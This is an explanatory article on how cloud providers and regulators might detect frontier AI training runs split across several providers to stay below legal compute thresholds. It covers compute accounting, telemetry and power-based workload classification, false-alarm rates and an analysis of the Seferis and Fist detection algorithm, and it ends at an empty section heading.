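# Detecting AI training runs split across several cloud providers

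## Training runs, compute thresholds and what splitting a run means

Companies that build large AI models often rent the chips they train them on from a compute provider, usually a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and they can rent from more than one. Laws in the European Union and some US states put extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. A developer who wanted to avoid those duties could divide the training among several providers, so that each saw only a part that looked too small to matter. AI governance researchers call this compute structuring. Whether anyone could detect it depends partly on engineering and partly on what competing providers are allowed to tell each other about their customers.

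### How much compute a training run takes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computing job that sets them. The software takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the real text, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with new batches, over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The long first stage is called pre-training, and shorter rounds of fine-tuning usually follow.

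Engineers measure the size of such a job, its compute, in FLOP: floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or one multiplication. There are two ways to estimate it, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, go through both. One starts from the design of the model. A prediction for one token costs about two operations per parameter. Going back through the model to find the corrections costs about twice that, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

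C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but this makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens), while a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

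A cloud provider normally doesn't know N or D, because customers keep both secret. It does know how many chips it rented out and for how long, so it can use the other estimate: number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put it at between 20% and 60% for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish.

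The second method shows what kind of customer the laws are aimed at. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) says that a developer needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP/s (989 × 10^12 operations per second) in the 16-bit number format common in training, and 90 days are 7,776,000 seconds, so 60,000 of them at 34% utilisation would actually perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

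- Real speed of one chip: 989 × 10^12 × 0.34 ≈ 3.36 × 10^14 FLOP per second
- Work of one chip in 90 days: 3.36 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.61 × 10^21 FLOP
- Chips needed: 10^26 ÷ (2.61 × 10^21) ≈ 38,000

Using Erben and colleagues' rounder peak speed of 10^15 also gives about 38,000 chips. Getting 60,000 would require utilisation nearer 22% or a run that finishes in 57 days. Both estimates are in the tens of thousands, so Heim and colleagues' general point still holds. But a regulator looking for clusters of 60,000 chips would miss some that are a third smaller and could do the same job.

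A single H100 would need more than 9,000 years for this run, so many chips have to share the work. They must exchange a great deal of data, and this expensive hardware sits idle if the data arrives late. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the usual arrangements. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own portion of the text. After every step, all the groups combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. The largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers also split the model itself, either by putting different layers on different chips or by spreading one layer over several. Those chips then have to pass intermediate results to each other on every pass through the model.

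Developers have traditionally trained on tightly connected chips in one large data centre. This made compute attractive to regulators because, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), such sites are easy to detect and belong to only a few companies.

### The thresholds in law

The EU has the lowest threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. At the speed calculated above, about 3,800 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Training Llama 3.1 took almost four times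 that much compute.

California set its threshold ten times higher. Its law SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to another firm, Alston & Bird. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states, developers that meet the compute test have additional obligations as "large" developers if their annual revenue is above $500 million. New York adopted this revenue test in place of one based on compute, according to Morrison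 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

No federal counterpart is in force. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Heim and colleagues used the order as their case study while it was in force. Their technical points still hold, but the legal setting they describe no longer exists.

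All these thresholds apply to the model, regardless of who owns the machines. A developer who spreads 2 × 10^26 FLOP over four providers has still trained a model above California's threshold and must still meet the law's requirements. The European rule likewise counts the "cumulative amount of computation used for training". Splitting a run therefore makes a breach harder to notice without changing the developer's obligations. Regulators start from what the developer declares, and Erben and colleagues worry that a developer will understate a run or not declare it at all. Cloud providers' records are one of the few outside checks on either, and splitting a run weakens that check.

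### Two ways to split a run

The term "structuring" comes from banking. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits across accounts and days to avoid being reported. In AI, structuring means splitting a training run among accounts or providers so that each part stays below a threshold. Seferis and Fist also use the term for disguising a training job as some other kind of work, but they too use it mainly for splitting.

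A developer can run the parts one after another, training at one provider and then continuing from the partly trained parameters at the next. The developer can also run them at the same time, keeping a copy of the model at each provider and periodically exchanging updates between the copies.

If the run of 38,000 chips and 90 days is divided equally among three providers, each supplies about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, whether the parts run one after another or at the same time. That is a third of the Californian threshold, though still well over the European one. In the sequential case, each provider has 38,000 chips at work for 30 days. The size of the cluster is a clue that it may be part of a larger run, so Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate at which a customer uses compute as well as the total. In the parallel case, each provider has fewer than 13,000 chips at work for the full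 90 days. This cluster is less conspicuous, but data has to travel between the providers throughout the run.

Seferis and Fist consider the sequential form the most straightforward and economical, since it changes the logistics but barely changes the technical work. Parallel splitting used to seem far-fetched because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer training methods let the copies of a model synchronise much less often, in many cases cutting the traffic by a factor of about 500. Kryś and colleagues report that start-ups have used such methods to pre-train models of around 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

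These efforts are still far from producing a frontier model. The start-ups' models did worse on benchmarks than others of their size. The experiments that Seferis and Fist reviewed used 32 chips, in four servers of eight, while a run at the Californian threshold needs tens of thousands. Kryś and colleagues think parallel structuring has become much more feasible but say they are unsure whether anyone will try it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. Nobody has yet settled whether it will.

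Honest developers split runs too. A large run now draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to obtain at one site, and both OpenAI (for GPT-4.5) and Google (for Gemini 1.5) have trained a model across several data centres. A system that found every split run would therefore also find many legitimate ones. Whether a split run counts as structuring depends on the developer's purpose, which chip-hour records don't show.

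### Why several providers see less than one

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers verify who their large customers are and who owns them. A provider could then be expected to notice when one company is behind several of its own accounts, and Egan and Heim suppose that providers already do something similar to stop customers from evading their terms. To detect a company with accounts at different providers, the providers would have to share information, and Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. They asked the Department of Commerce to work out guidance with the two federal antitrust authorities, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission.

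A year later, Heim and colleagues called detection "relatively straightforward" when a run is spread over several data centres of a single provider, because that provider has a consolidated view of its machines and customers. Nobody has that view when the run is spread over several providers, and assembling it would mean pooling commercially sensitive records, which may raise antitrust problems. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) accordingly list detecting workloads split across accounts, providers or clusters as an unsolved problem in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*.

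Heim and colleagues argue that evading a threshold by splitting a run would be hard for a new generation of models, which tends to need about ten times the compute of the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every part of a next-generation run below it, and hardly that many have enough chips. The argument is strong for very large runs. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training. If so, a run of ten times the threshold must put more compute than the threshold on at least one of them, and this would be visible in that provider's own records. The argument is much weaker for runs just above the threshold. A run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP needs only three parts to stay below California's threshold, and a run the size of Llama 3.1's would need only four to stay below Europe's. Parallel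 splitting also lets smaller providers take part, since a provider without room for a whole frontier run may have room for a fraction of one.

Detecting those runs depends on pooled records. Seferis and Fist are optimistic about detection, but they assume that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body. They acknowledge that this happens only in part today and that the main obstacle is political and legislative. The records would show which customer rented how many chips and for how long. A rival provider could use them to work out whose contract is about to end or how much spare capacity a competitor has, and set its prices accordingly. Pooling is technically simple because there are only a few providers' databases to compare, but competition authorities have the most reason to distrust exchanges of customer data among a few dominant sellers. Heim and colleagues expected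 their oversight measures to have little effect on competition, because the measures would affect only the largest customers. They also noted that the market for large-scale compute was concentrated enough to have drawn inquiries from the Federal Trade Commission and its British counterpart.

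## How one provider can recognise training on its own machines

To recognise a large training run, a provider has to work out what kind of job a customer's chips are running and how much computation it has used. AI governance researchers call these tasks workload classification and compute accounting. The provider has to do both without reading the customer's code or data, because cloud contracts generally allow such access only when the machines need maintenance or the law requires it.

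### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that could help into five kinds, drawing on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies.

| Kind of data | Examples | Already collected? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
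| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Node (a single server) | How busy each chip and its memory are | By some providers | Partly, usually at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, training data, training settings | No | Depends on the method of checking |

Providers already use the customer, billing and cluster data to send invoices and find faulty machines, so a monitoring scheme would mostly put existing records to a new use. Reading workload data, however, would plainly breach the customer's confidentiality, and providers design their systems so that they normally can't. Node data is less clear-cut. It describes the hardware, but Heim and colleagues warn that some readings could expose details of what the customer is processing.

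Billing data is the hardest to falsify because the provider itself counts the chips a customer rents. A developer can register under a misleading name, but if it needs 10,000 chips, it still has to rent that many.

How a provider rents out its servers also affects what it can see. It usually runs its own software between the customer and the hardware, and this software can measure how busy the chips are. Under a "bare metal" contract, the customer runs all the software on the server, which makes node data hard to obtain. The provider still runs the network and supplies the electricity, so it can collect cluster data. Heim and colleagues hope providers can learn about the workload itself through trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that might let customers prove facts about their code without showing it.

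### Counting the computation

The simplest estimate needs only the invoice. Heim and colleagues call it theoretical compute accounting. It is the chip-based formula given earlier, with an assumed figure for utilisation. Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days and utilisation is somewhere between 20% and 60%:

- Peak speed of the cluster: 4,000 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second
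- The most it could do in 90 days: 3.96 × 10^18 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP
- What it probably did: between 0.6 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls inside that range, so the provider can't tell from the invoice alone whether the customer crossed it. But these chips could not have reached the Californian threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even at 100% utilisation and in the 8-bit number format, in which an H100 runs twice as fast. For most customers, the same estimate will rule out a frontier run, because they never rented enough hardware for one.

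Empirical compute accounting replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. The provider multiplies each chip's measured utilisation by its peak speed, then adds up the results over all the chips and the whole rental period. Chips have built-in counters for the instructions they carry out, but where the provider can't read those, it can estimate the work from memory traffic, traffic between servers or power draw. Estimates from power need calibrating for each type of chip, because power draw doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the work done.

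The obvious reading, GPU (graphics processing unit) utilisation, is also easy to misuse, because it is normally the share of time in which the chip is doing anything at all, however slowly. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs on which a single project developed medical language models. Jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median GPU utilisation of 98.4%, but when Konishi and colleagues ran a standard training benchmark on the same cluster, the chips reached only 36% to 41% of their peak speed. A provider that put 98% into the formula would overstate the compute of a run like the benchmark more than twofold. Counters that record operations separately for each number format would be much better, but Heim and colleagues say that providers don't usually collect them for an individual customer and that the terms of service would have to cover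 it.

Even a perfect count of a customer's computation would only set an upper limit on the size of any one training run. The customer might have used 10^25 FLOP to train one large model, to train 20 small ones, or to answer users' questions with a finished model (inference). To find out which, the provider has to classify the work.

### Telling training from other work

Large-scale training uses computing resources in a recognisable way. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between the servers and little communication with the internet. Chip use for inference, by contrast, tends to rise and fall with demand.

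Researchers had already trained software to recognise types of job from hardware readings, in one case with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model. Heim and colleagues were cautious about these results because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine, and real customers' jobs are messier. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues still listed reliable classification from hardware readings as an open problem.

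The most thorough test since then is in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They used nine routine hardware readings, or telemetry, from Nvidia's standard management software: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving into and out of the chip. They took each reading once a second, which does not measurably slow the job. A more detailed monitoring tool they considered makes a job at least 13 times slower.

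Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the readings to calculate features such as average power and how regularly the signals repeated. They gave these features to a random forest, a program that takes a vote among decision trees (400 in this case), and tested it on runs it had not learned from.

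The program classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows in which training was going on (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows without training (its false-positive rate). When Rahman and Tajdari tested it on a GPU model they had left out of the learning data, its accuracy on undisguised jobs was never below 99.4%. This matters because providers replace their chips every few years, though new training methods could also change the readings.

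Rahman and Tajdari attribute the result to physics. Training on a token takes three times as much computation as predicting one, and no developer can avoid the extra work. But a provider doesn't know how many tokens a customer has processed, and a chip making predictions can do as much work as one that is training if it handles about three times as many tokens. Total energy therefore can't separate the two. Some of the evidence has to come from the pattern over time, which the program does use, including how quickly a job's memory use rises and then levels off.

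Disguised jobs are harder to classify, and accuracy on the most difficult unfamiliar ones was between 43% and 87%.

The tests also used no more than eight GPUs, or one server, while a run at the Californian threshold needs about 38,000. Rahman and Tajdari found that training on several GPUs was easier to recognise than training on one, because the chips exchange data in a distinctive way. That suggests larger jobs might be easier still, but this extrapolates across more than three orders of magnitude.

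*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence from larger clusters on a related problem, finding out which chips are working together. It describes a system that the Chinese provider Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong built to diagnose slow training jobs. Huawei Cloud knew which machines each customer had rented but not which jobs were running on them. It also had the network's flow records, which list the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer.

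Chips in one training job exchange data with each other and not with chips in other jobs. The algorithm therefore starts with every chip in its own group and merges two groups whenever a record shows data passing between them. Traffic inside a single server never reaches the network switches, so a final step merges groups that occupy the same set of servers. From one minute of records on 2,880 GPUs, this method found 19 jobs, and the teams running them confirmed the result. In tests on jobs of 1,024 GPUs, the system also worked out how the developers had divided the model among the chips and reconstructed the timing of the training steps to within 0.3%.

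These results show that a provider can work out the size of a job without the customer's help. Compute accounting depends on this, because the provider has to know which chips' operations to add together. The results don't show that the system could tell training from inference, because it runs on a platform for training.

### Measuring from outside the machines

A provider can trust the readings from its own servers when an outside customer is using them. A regulator has less reason to trust them if the provider is also the developer, as many AI companies are, because whoever controls the server's software can report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings in that case.

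One way around this problem is to measure the electric current a chip draws. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. The probe took ten million samples a second while the chip ran 17 models, each in inference and in three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses a similar probe to check an operator's declaration of what it is running. An inspector, who owns the probe, compares the current with earlier recordings of permitted work.

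Nobody is likely to put a probe on each of 38,000 chips, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on the supply to a whole facility would be enough. The method relies on a regular cycle in training. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, drawing a lot of power, and then all exchange their corrections, drawing less. The facility's power draw therefore rises and falls about once a second. Inference servers handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power draw varies without a regular cycle.

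The difficulty is that the beat wanders. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested link can change the pace for seconds or hours. A test that looks for a peak at one fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a moving frequency:

1. Cut a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
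2. For each frame, measure the strength of the ripple at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that collects the most strength while changing frequency as little as possible.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's score is above a set limit.

Written out, the score is

V = (1/n) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

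Here n is the number of frames, and k_j is the frequency that the path takes in frame j. L is the logarithm of the relative strength at that frequency. The second sum adds up all the steps from one frequency to another, and λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1, is the penalty for each step. A real training beat scores highly even while it drifts, because the strength along the path outweighs the penalties. Random fluctuations are strong at different frequencies in successive frames, so a path that followed them would incur a penalty for every jump.

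Kimpson and colleagues set the limit so that 1% of recordings from a facility doing inference would exceed it. Their method detected every undisguised training run when the beat drifted moderately, and 96% when it drifted most. The fixed-frequency test detected 98% with a steady beat but only 23% with a drift of 0.4 cycles per second. An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Rahman and Tajdari's counters also take one reading a second, so their program probably relies mainly on other clues.

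The inspector doesn't have to trust the operator, because the inspector chooses, installs and owns the meter. The operator can't edit the meter's readings, although it can change what its machines do. It also doesn't have to hand over any code, data or records.

All of these detection rates come from simulated power data. The simulation of training is based on published measurements from real data centres, but Kimpson and colleagues built the simulation of inference themselves and have not checked it against recordings. This is a serious gap, because the false-alarm rate depends entirely on how inference draws power. The method could also mistake other activity for training, since inference on a large batch of stored documents can produce a similar beat, as can the chips' own power management. The number of FLOP a run has used can't be worked out from the beat, so the meter could prompt an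 inspection but could not replace compute accounting.

### False alarms

Because large training runs are rare, even an error rate of a few per cent can make most of a provider's alarms false. Suppose a provider handles 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are large training runs and the other 9,990 involve no training, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole jobs. The provider would find all 10 runs, or miss one at worst. It would also flag 3.06% of the other jobs, or about 306, so only about 3% of its alarms would be right.

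The provider can rule out most jobs by checking their size first, which takes no extra measurement because the number of chips is already on the invoice. On the SAKURAONE cluster, jobs on 17 or more servers made up only 3.3% of all jobs but took 73.3% of the GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found a similar imbalance in two other clusters. Pre-training accounted for 0.9% of jobs but 69.5% of GPU time in one, and 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of GPU time in the other. Pre-training jobs often needed more than 100 GPUs, while model-testing jobs, which were far more numerous, typically needed fewer than four.

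If the provider classifies only the largest 3.3% of its 10,000 jobs, it has 330 to check. Assuming all 10 training runs are among them, the other 320 are not training runs. A stricter cut-off might leave 50.

| Jobs checked | Innocent jobs among them | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 9,990 | 306 | 3% |
| Largest 330 | 320 | 10 | 50% |
| Largest 50 | 40 | 1 | 89% |

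A provider could realistically set a strict cut-off on the number of servers a customer uses. Seventeen servers of eight H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation, less than a twentieth of the European threshold. A customer would need about 480 such servers to reach the threshold in that time. The provider could also filter by job length, since fewer than 5% of the jobs in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* lasted more than a day.

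The example is easier than a real case because many of the other large jobs on a real cloud would also be training, only of smaller models. The program would correctly flag them, and the provider would have to use compute accounting to see which were anywhere near a threshold. The 3.06% rate is also for small machines, and nobody knows what it would be for large ones.

A provider can reduce false alarms by combining its readings over time. A facility under Kimpson and colleagues' meter produces 288 five-minute recordings a day. With a 1% error rate on each, an honest operator would set off the alarm about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues added a test that accumulates evidence from one recording to the next, and it raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A provider could do the same with 30-second windows. This would reduce chance errors, but it would not help when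 a job that isn't training looks like training the whole time.

Heim and colleagues suggest that customers who rent enough hardware for a frontier run should declare what it is for. The provider would check the declaration against its own readings and follow up where the two disagree or the readings are unclear. Staff can contact every flagged customer when there are 10 or 20 alarms, but are much less likely to do so when there are 300.

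### One company's data centres and another's

If a provider applies a size filter to each job separately, a developer could evade it by dividing a run into jobs that all look small. This problem is manageable within one company.

Because the company has one customer register, it can compare the owners, payment cards and IP addresses behind accounts that a developer opens in Ohio and Ireland. It also has one billing system, so it can add up the chip-hours from every site before it applies any filter. If all three parts of the run described earlier were on its machines, it would count 10^26 FLOP in total.

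The provider also has one network. When two of its data centres exchange updates to a model, it owns the machines at both ends, and its records can cover both. The grouping method that Jiang and colleagues used ignores customer names, so given flow records from both sites, it should in principle group the chips into one job even if the developer rented them under two names. This is an inference from how the method works, because Jiang and colleagues tested it only within a single cluster. The method would also miss a run whose parts follow one another, because those chips never exchange updates. For such a run, the provider would have to rely on its register and bills, which might show, for instance, that a customer gave up 38,000 chips at one site and took 38,000 at another the next day.

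Once a second company is involved, a provider can no longer rely on its customer register, because each company checks only its own customers and doesn't know whom the other has signed up. The same developer can be listed as a parent company in one register and a subsidiary in the other. Neither company can work out the total FLOP from its bills either. Each can calculate its own share as accurately as its data allow, but doesn't know the other's.

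Splitting a run across companies weakens the network evidence but doesn't eliminate it. Traffic to the other company now goes to an outside address, but the first provider can still measure how much leaves and when, and often already does so for billing. Heim and colleagues regard this traffic as a possible sign that machines elsewhere are taking part in a run, since frontier training otherwise makes little use of the internet. But the provider can't see what the machines at the other address are doing, and training methods that synchronise less often make the signal weaker still. If the parts run one after another, only the partly trained model has to be transferred. Saved copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on SAKURAONE ran to several terabytes, and customers have ordinary reasons to move files of that size, such as making a backup or changing supplier.

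Each provider is left with the evidence it can gather in its own data centres. If three providers host the three-part run in parallel, each has a customer with nearly 13,000 chips, far above any sensible size filter. The counters would still look like training, and the power draw would still rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Each provider could correctly conclude that it was hosting a large training run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, but this is well short of California's threshold of 10^26, so none would have grounds to report a run of that size. This is why *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls detection "challenging" when providers don't share information.

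## The Seferis and Fist algorithm for finding a split run

When each provider knows only its own part of a run, somebody has to add the parts up. Seferis and Fist propose an algorithm for doing this. They list the ways a developer could split or disguise a run, give two short algorithms in pseudocode, and reason about which of these ways the algorithms would catch. Nobody ran the algorithms on real or simulated records, so their detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. The paper was published in March 2026 in the proceedings of the AI research conference AAAI, but the split-training experiments it discusses date from 2023 and 2024, and such training has changed since then.

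### The five assumptions

The argument depends on five assumptions about providers and their customers:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Those providers can record the size, length, network traffic and energy use of every job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They know who their customers are, through a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme.
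4. They report large jobs, and who owns them, to each other or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training in a reasonable time, which means about 18 months at most.

The fifth assumption explains the algorithm's purpose, which is to slow down a determined developer. Seferis and Fist don't think anyone can stop such a developer from ever training a frontier model. A typical run takes about 100 days, and they count it as "effectively safe" if a developer can avoid notice only by stretching the run to three years or more, because by then the state of the art will have advanced and regulators will have had time to react. That makes sense if the main worry is who reaches the frontier first, but it is less reassuring if the worry is a particular dangerous capability, because the delayed model would still have it.

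### Sorting the jobs

The first algorithm gives every job one of three labels. The provider asks the customer what the job is for and, if the customer says training, accepts that answer. Otherwise, the provider compares three numbers with preset limits: the job's total compute (limit C), its compute per second (limit R) and the speed at which its servers exchange data (limit B).

| What the provider finds | Label |
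|---|---|
| The customer declares training | Training |
| All three numbers reach their limits | Training |
| One or two reach their limits | Potentially training |
| None does | Non-training |

At this stage C has to be far below the legal threshold, because small jobs may be parts of a large one. Seferis and Fist suggest a C of 10^24 FLOP for a threshold of 10^26. About 380 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 34% utilisation.

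This test is deliberately much cruder than the classifiers described earlier, which look for patterns that a customer can disturb. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the work that training needs, so a job above the limits stays above them. This looks right for compute but doubtful for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less traffic between servers. Reaching one limit is still enough for the middle label, though, so a job of 10^24 FLOP can't pass as "non-training" however little its servers communicate.

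The drawback is that the middle label is very broad. It would apply to a company that uses 10^24 FLOP to answer users' questions, and to a climate simulation of the same size. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some jobs needlessly than miss a run, and they think this is acceptable because so few companies can pay for frontier training. That reason doesn't apply to jobs this small. The 380 chips are only about 1% of what a run at the Californian threshold needs, and many more companies can afford them. The label does less harm if it only determines which jobs go into the second algorithm.

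### Adding up one customer's jobs

The second algorithm starts from one customer's identifier and a list of that customer's jobs. It works through them like this:

1. Choose a period and collect the jobs in it that may be training.
2. Add up the compute of jobs that followed one another. Flag the customer if the total reaches C, or if the total divided by the time taken reaches R.
3. Find jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D. Add up their compute and apply the same two tests.
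4. Do the same for mixtures of sequential and parallel jobs, then move on to the next period.

C is now the legal threshold itself. R should be low enough that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. To estimate D, Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in a run, then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude as a safety margin. The algorithm only labels customers "to-be-inspected" so that people can look at their cases.

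The algorithm requires evidence that jobs belong together if they run in parallel, but not if they run one after another. It would therefore count a customer who trained ten unrelated models in a row, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP each, as reaching the Californian threshold, even though no single model came near it.

The pseudocode also has two gaps. Its job list includes only jobs that are running or booked, so the first part of a sequential run could drop off the list before the second part appears. Read literally, the pseudocode also collects only jobs with the label "potentially training", so it would skip a job that the customer had openly declared as training. Both gaps are easy to fix, and the surrounding text makes the intention clear enough. A trial on real records would probably have revealed them.

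### One run at four providers

Suppose a developer splits a 90-day run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four providers and trains on all four in parallel. Each provider supplies 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 11,500 H100s at 34% utilisation. That is less than a third of the Californian threshold, so no provider can tell from its own total that the run exceeds it. If all four records are collected in one place under one customer identifier, and the jobs exchange more data than D, the algorithm adds the four totals to get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and flags the developer.

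A provider can apply the rate test to its own records, without any pooling. If R is 10^26 FLOP spread over three years, the figures are:

- R: 10^26 ÷ 94.7 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Rate at each provider: 3 × 10^25 ÷ 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.86 × 10^18 FLOP per second

Each part runs at 3.7 times R, so all four providers would flag the customer on their own.

The test is even stronger if the parts run one after another. Each provider would then host about 46,000 H100s for 22 or 23 days, at nearly 15 times R. Splitting a run in time doesn't lower its rate, so Seferis and Fist's claim to catch sequential runs is convincing. A parallel split divides the rate by the number of providers, and the developer in this example would need 15 of them to keep every part below R.

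The number of providers, n, follows from the size of the run and how long it takes:

n > (X ÷ C) × (T_R ÷ T)

Here X is the run's total compute, C the legal threshold, T the length of the run and T_R the three years used to set R. To stay below C alone, the developer only needs n > X ÷ C. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this gives the following numbers of providers:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | To keep each part below C | To keep each part below R in a 90-day run | To keep each part below R in an 18-month run |
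|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 3 | 25 | 5 |
| 10^27 | 11 | 122 | 21 |

Heim and colleagues argue that a developer would need more than ten providers, but their argument is only about staying below C and is weak for runs just above the threshold. The rate test helps most with those runs. For a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days, it raises the number of providers needed from two to 15.

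It helps much less if the developer is patient. Over 18 months, which the fifth assumption allows, the four parts of the example would each run at about 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 60% of R, and no provider would flag any of them. A single job below R would take at least three years to produce a frontier model, but several together can do it sooner. To make R work against a run split across nine providers, the most that the first assumption permits, a regulator would have to divide it by nine.

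It is hard to say whether a developer could find 15 suitable providers. Seferis and Fist assume, without counting, that fewer than ten exist, and add that the precise number isn't significant. Heim and colleagues say only that the number is limited. Their 2024 paper names nine leading hyperscalers (companies with the largest data centres), but one of them, Meta, mostly uses its machines itself. Smaller companies also count when a run is parallel, because a developer with 15 providers needs only about 3,060 H100s from each.

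### Lawful customers above the rate limit

R is low for a limit meant to single out suspicious customers. It corresponds to about 3,100 H100s at 34% utilisation. In 90 days those chips perform 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a twelfth of the Californian threshold and slightly less than the European one. A developer who trained a model the size of Llama 3.1 in 90 days would run at more than four times R. The provider would flag the developer even though California's law doesn't apply to a model of that size. It would also flag a company that used the same number of chips just as heavily to serve a finished model, because the second algorithm includes every job that might be training.

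Dividing R by nine to deal with slow parallel runs would lower it to about 350 H100s. The European threshold causes a similar problem. With C at 10^25, R corresponds to about 310 H100s, so a job using all 800 chips of the Japanese SAKURAONE cluster at 34% utilisation would reach about two and a half times R.

The limits would probably have to fall further over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that each year developers need only about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability, and they want experts to revisit the limits regularly. If lawmakers cut California's threshold to a third of its original level after one year, R would drop to about 1,050 H100s.

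A provider could still use the rate test to decide which customers to ask about their plans. It can't treat a customer above R as a suspect, because most such customers will be doing something ordinary. To determine whether parallel jobs are parts of one run, the algorithm relies on the data they exchange.

### What low-communication training does to the traffic signal

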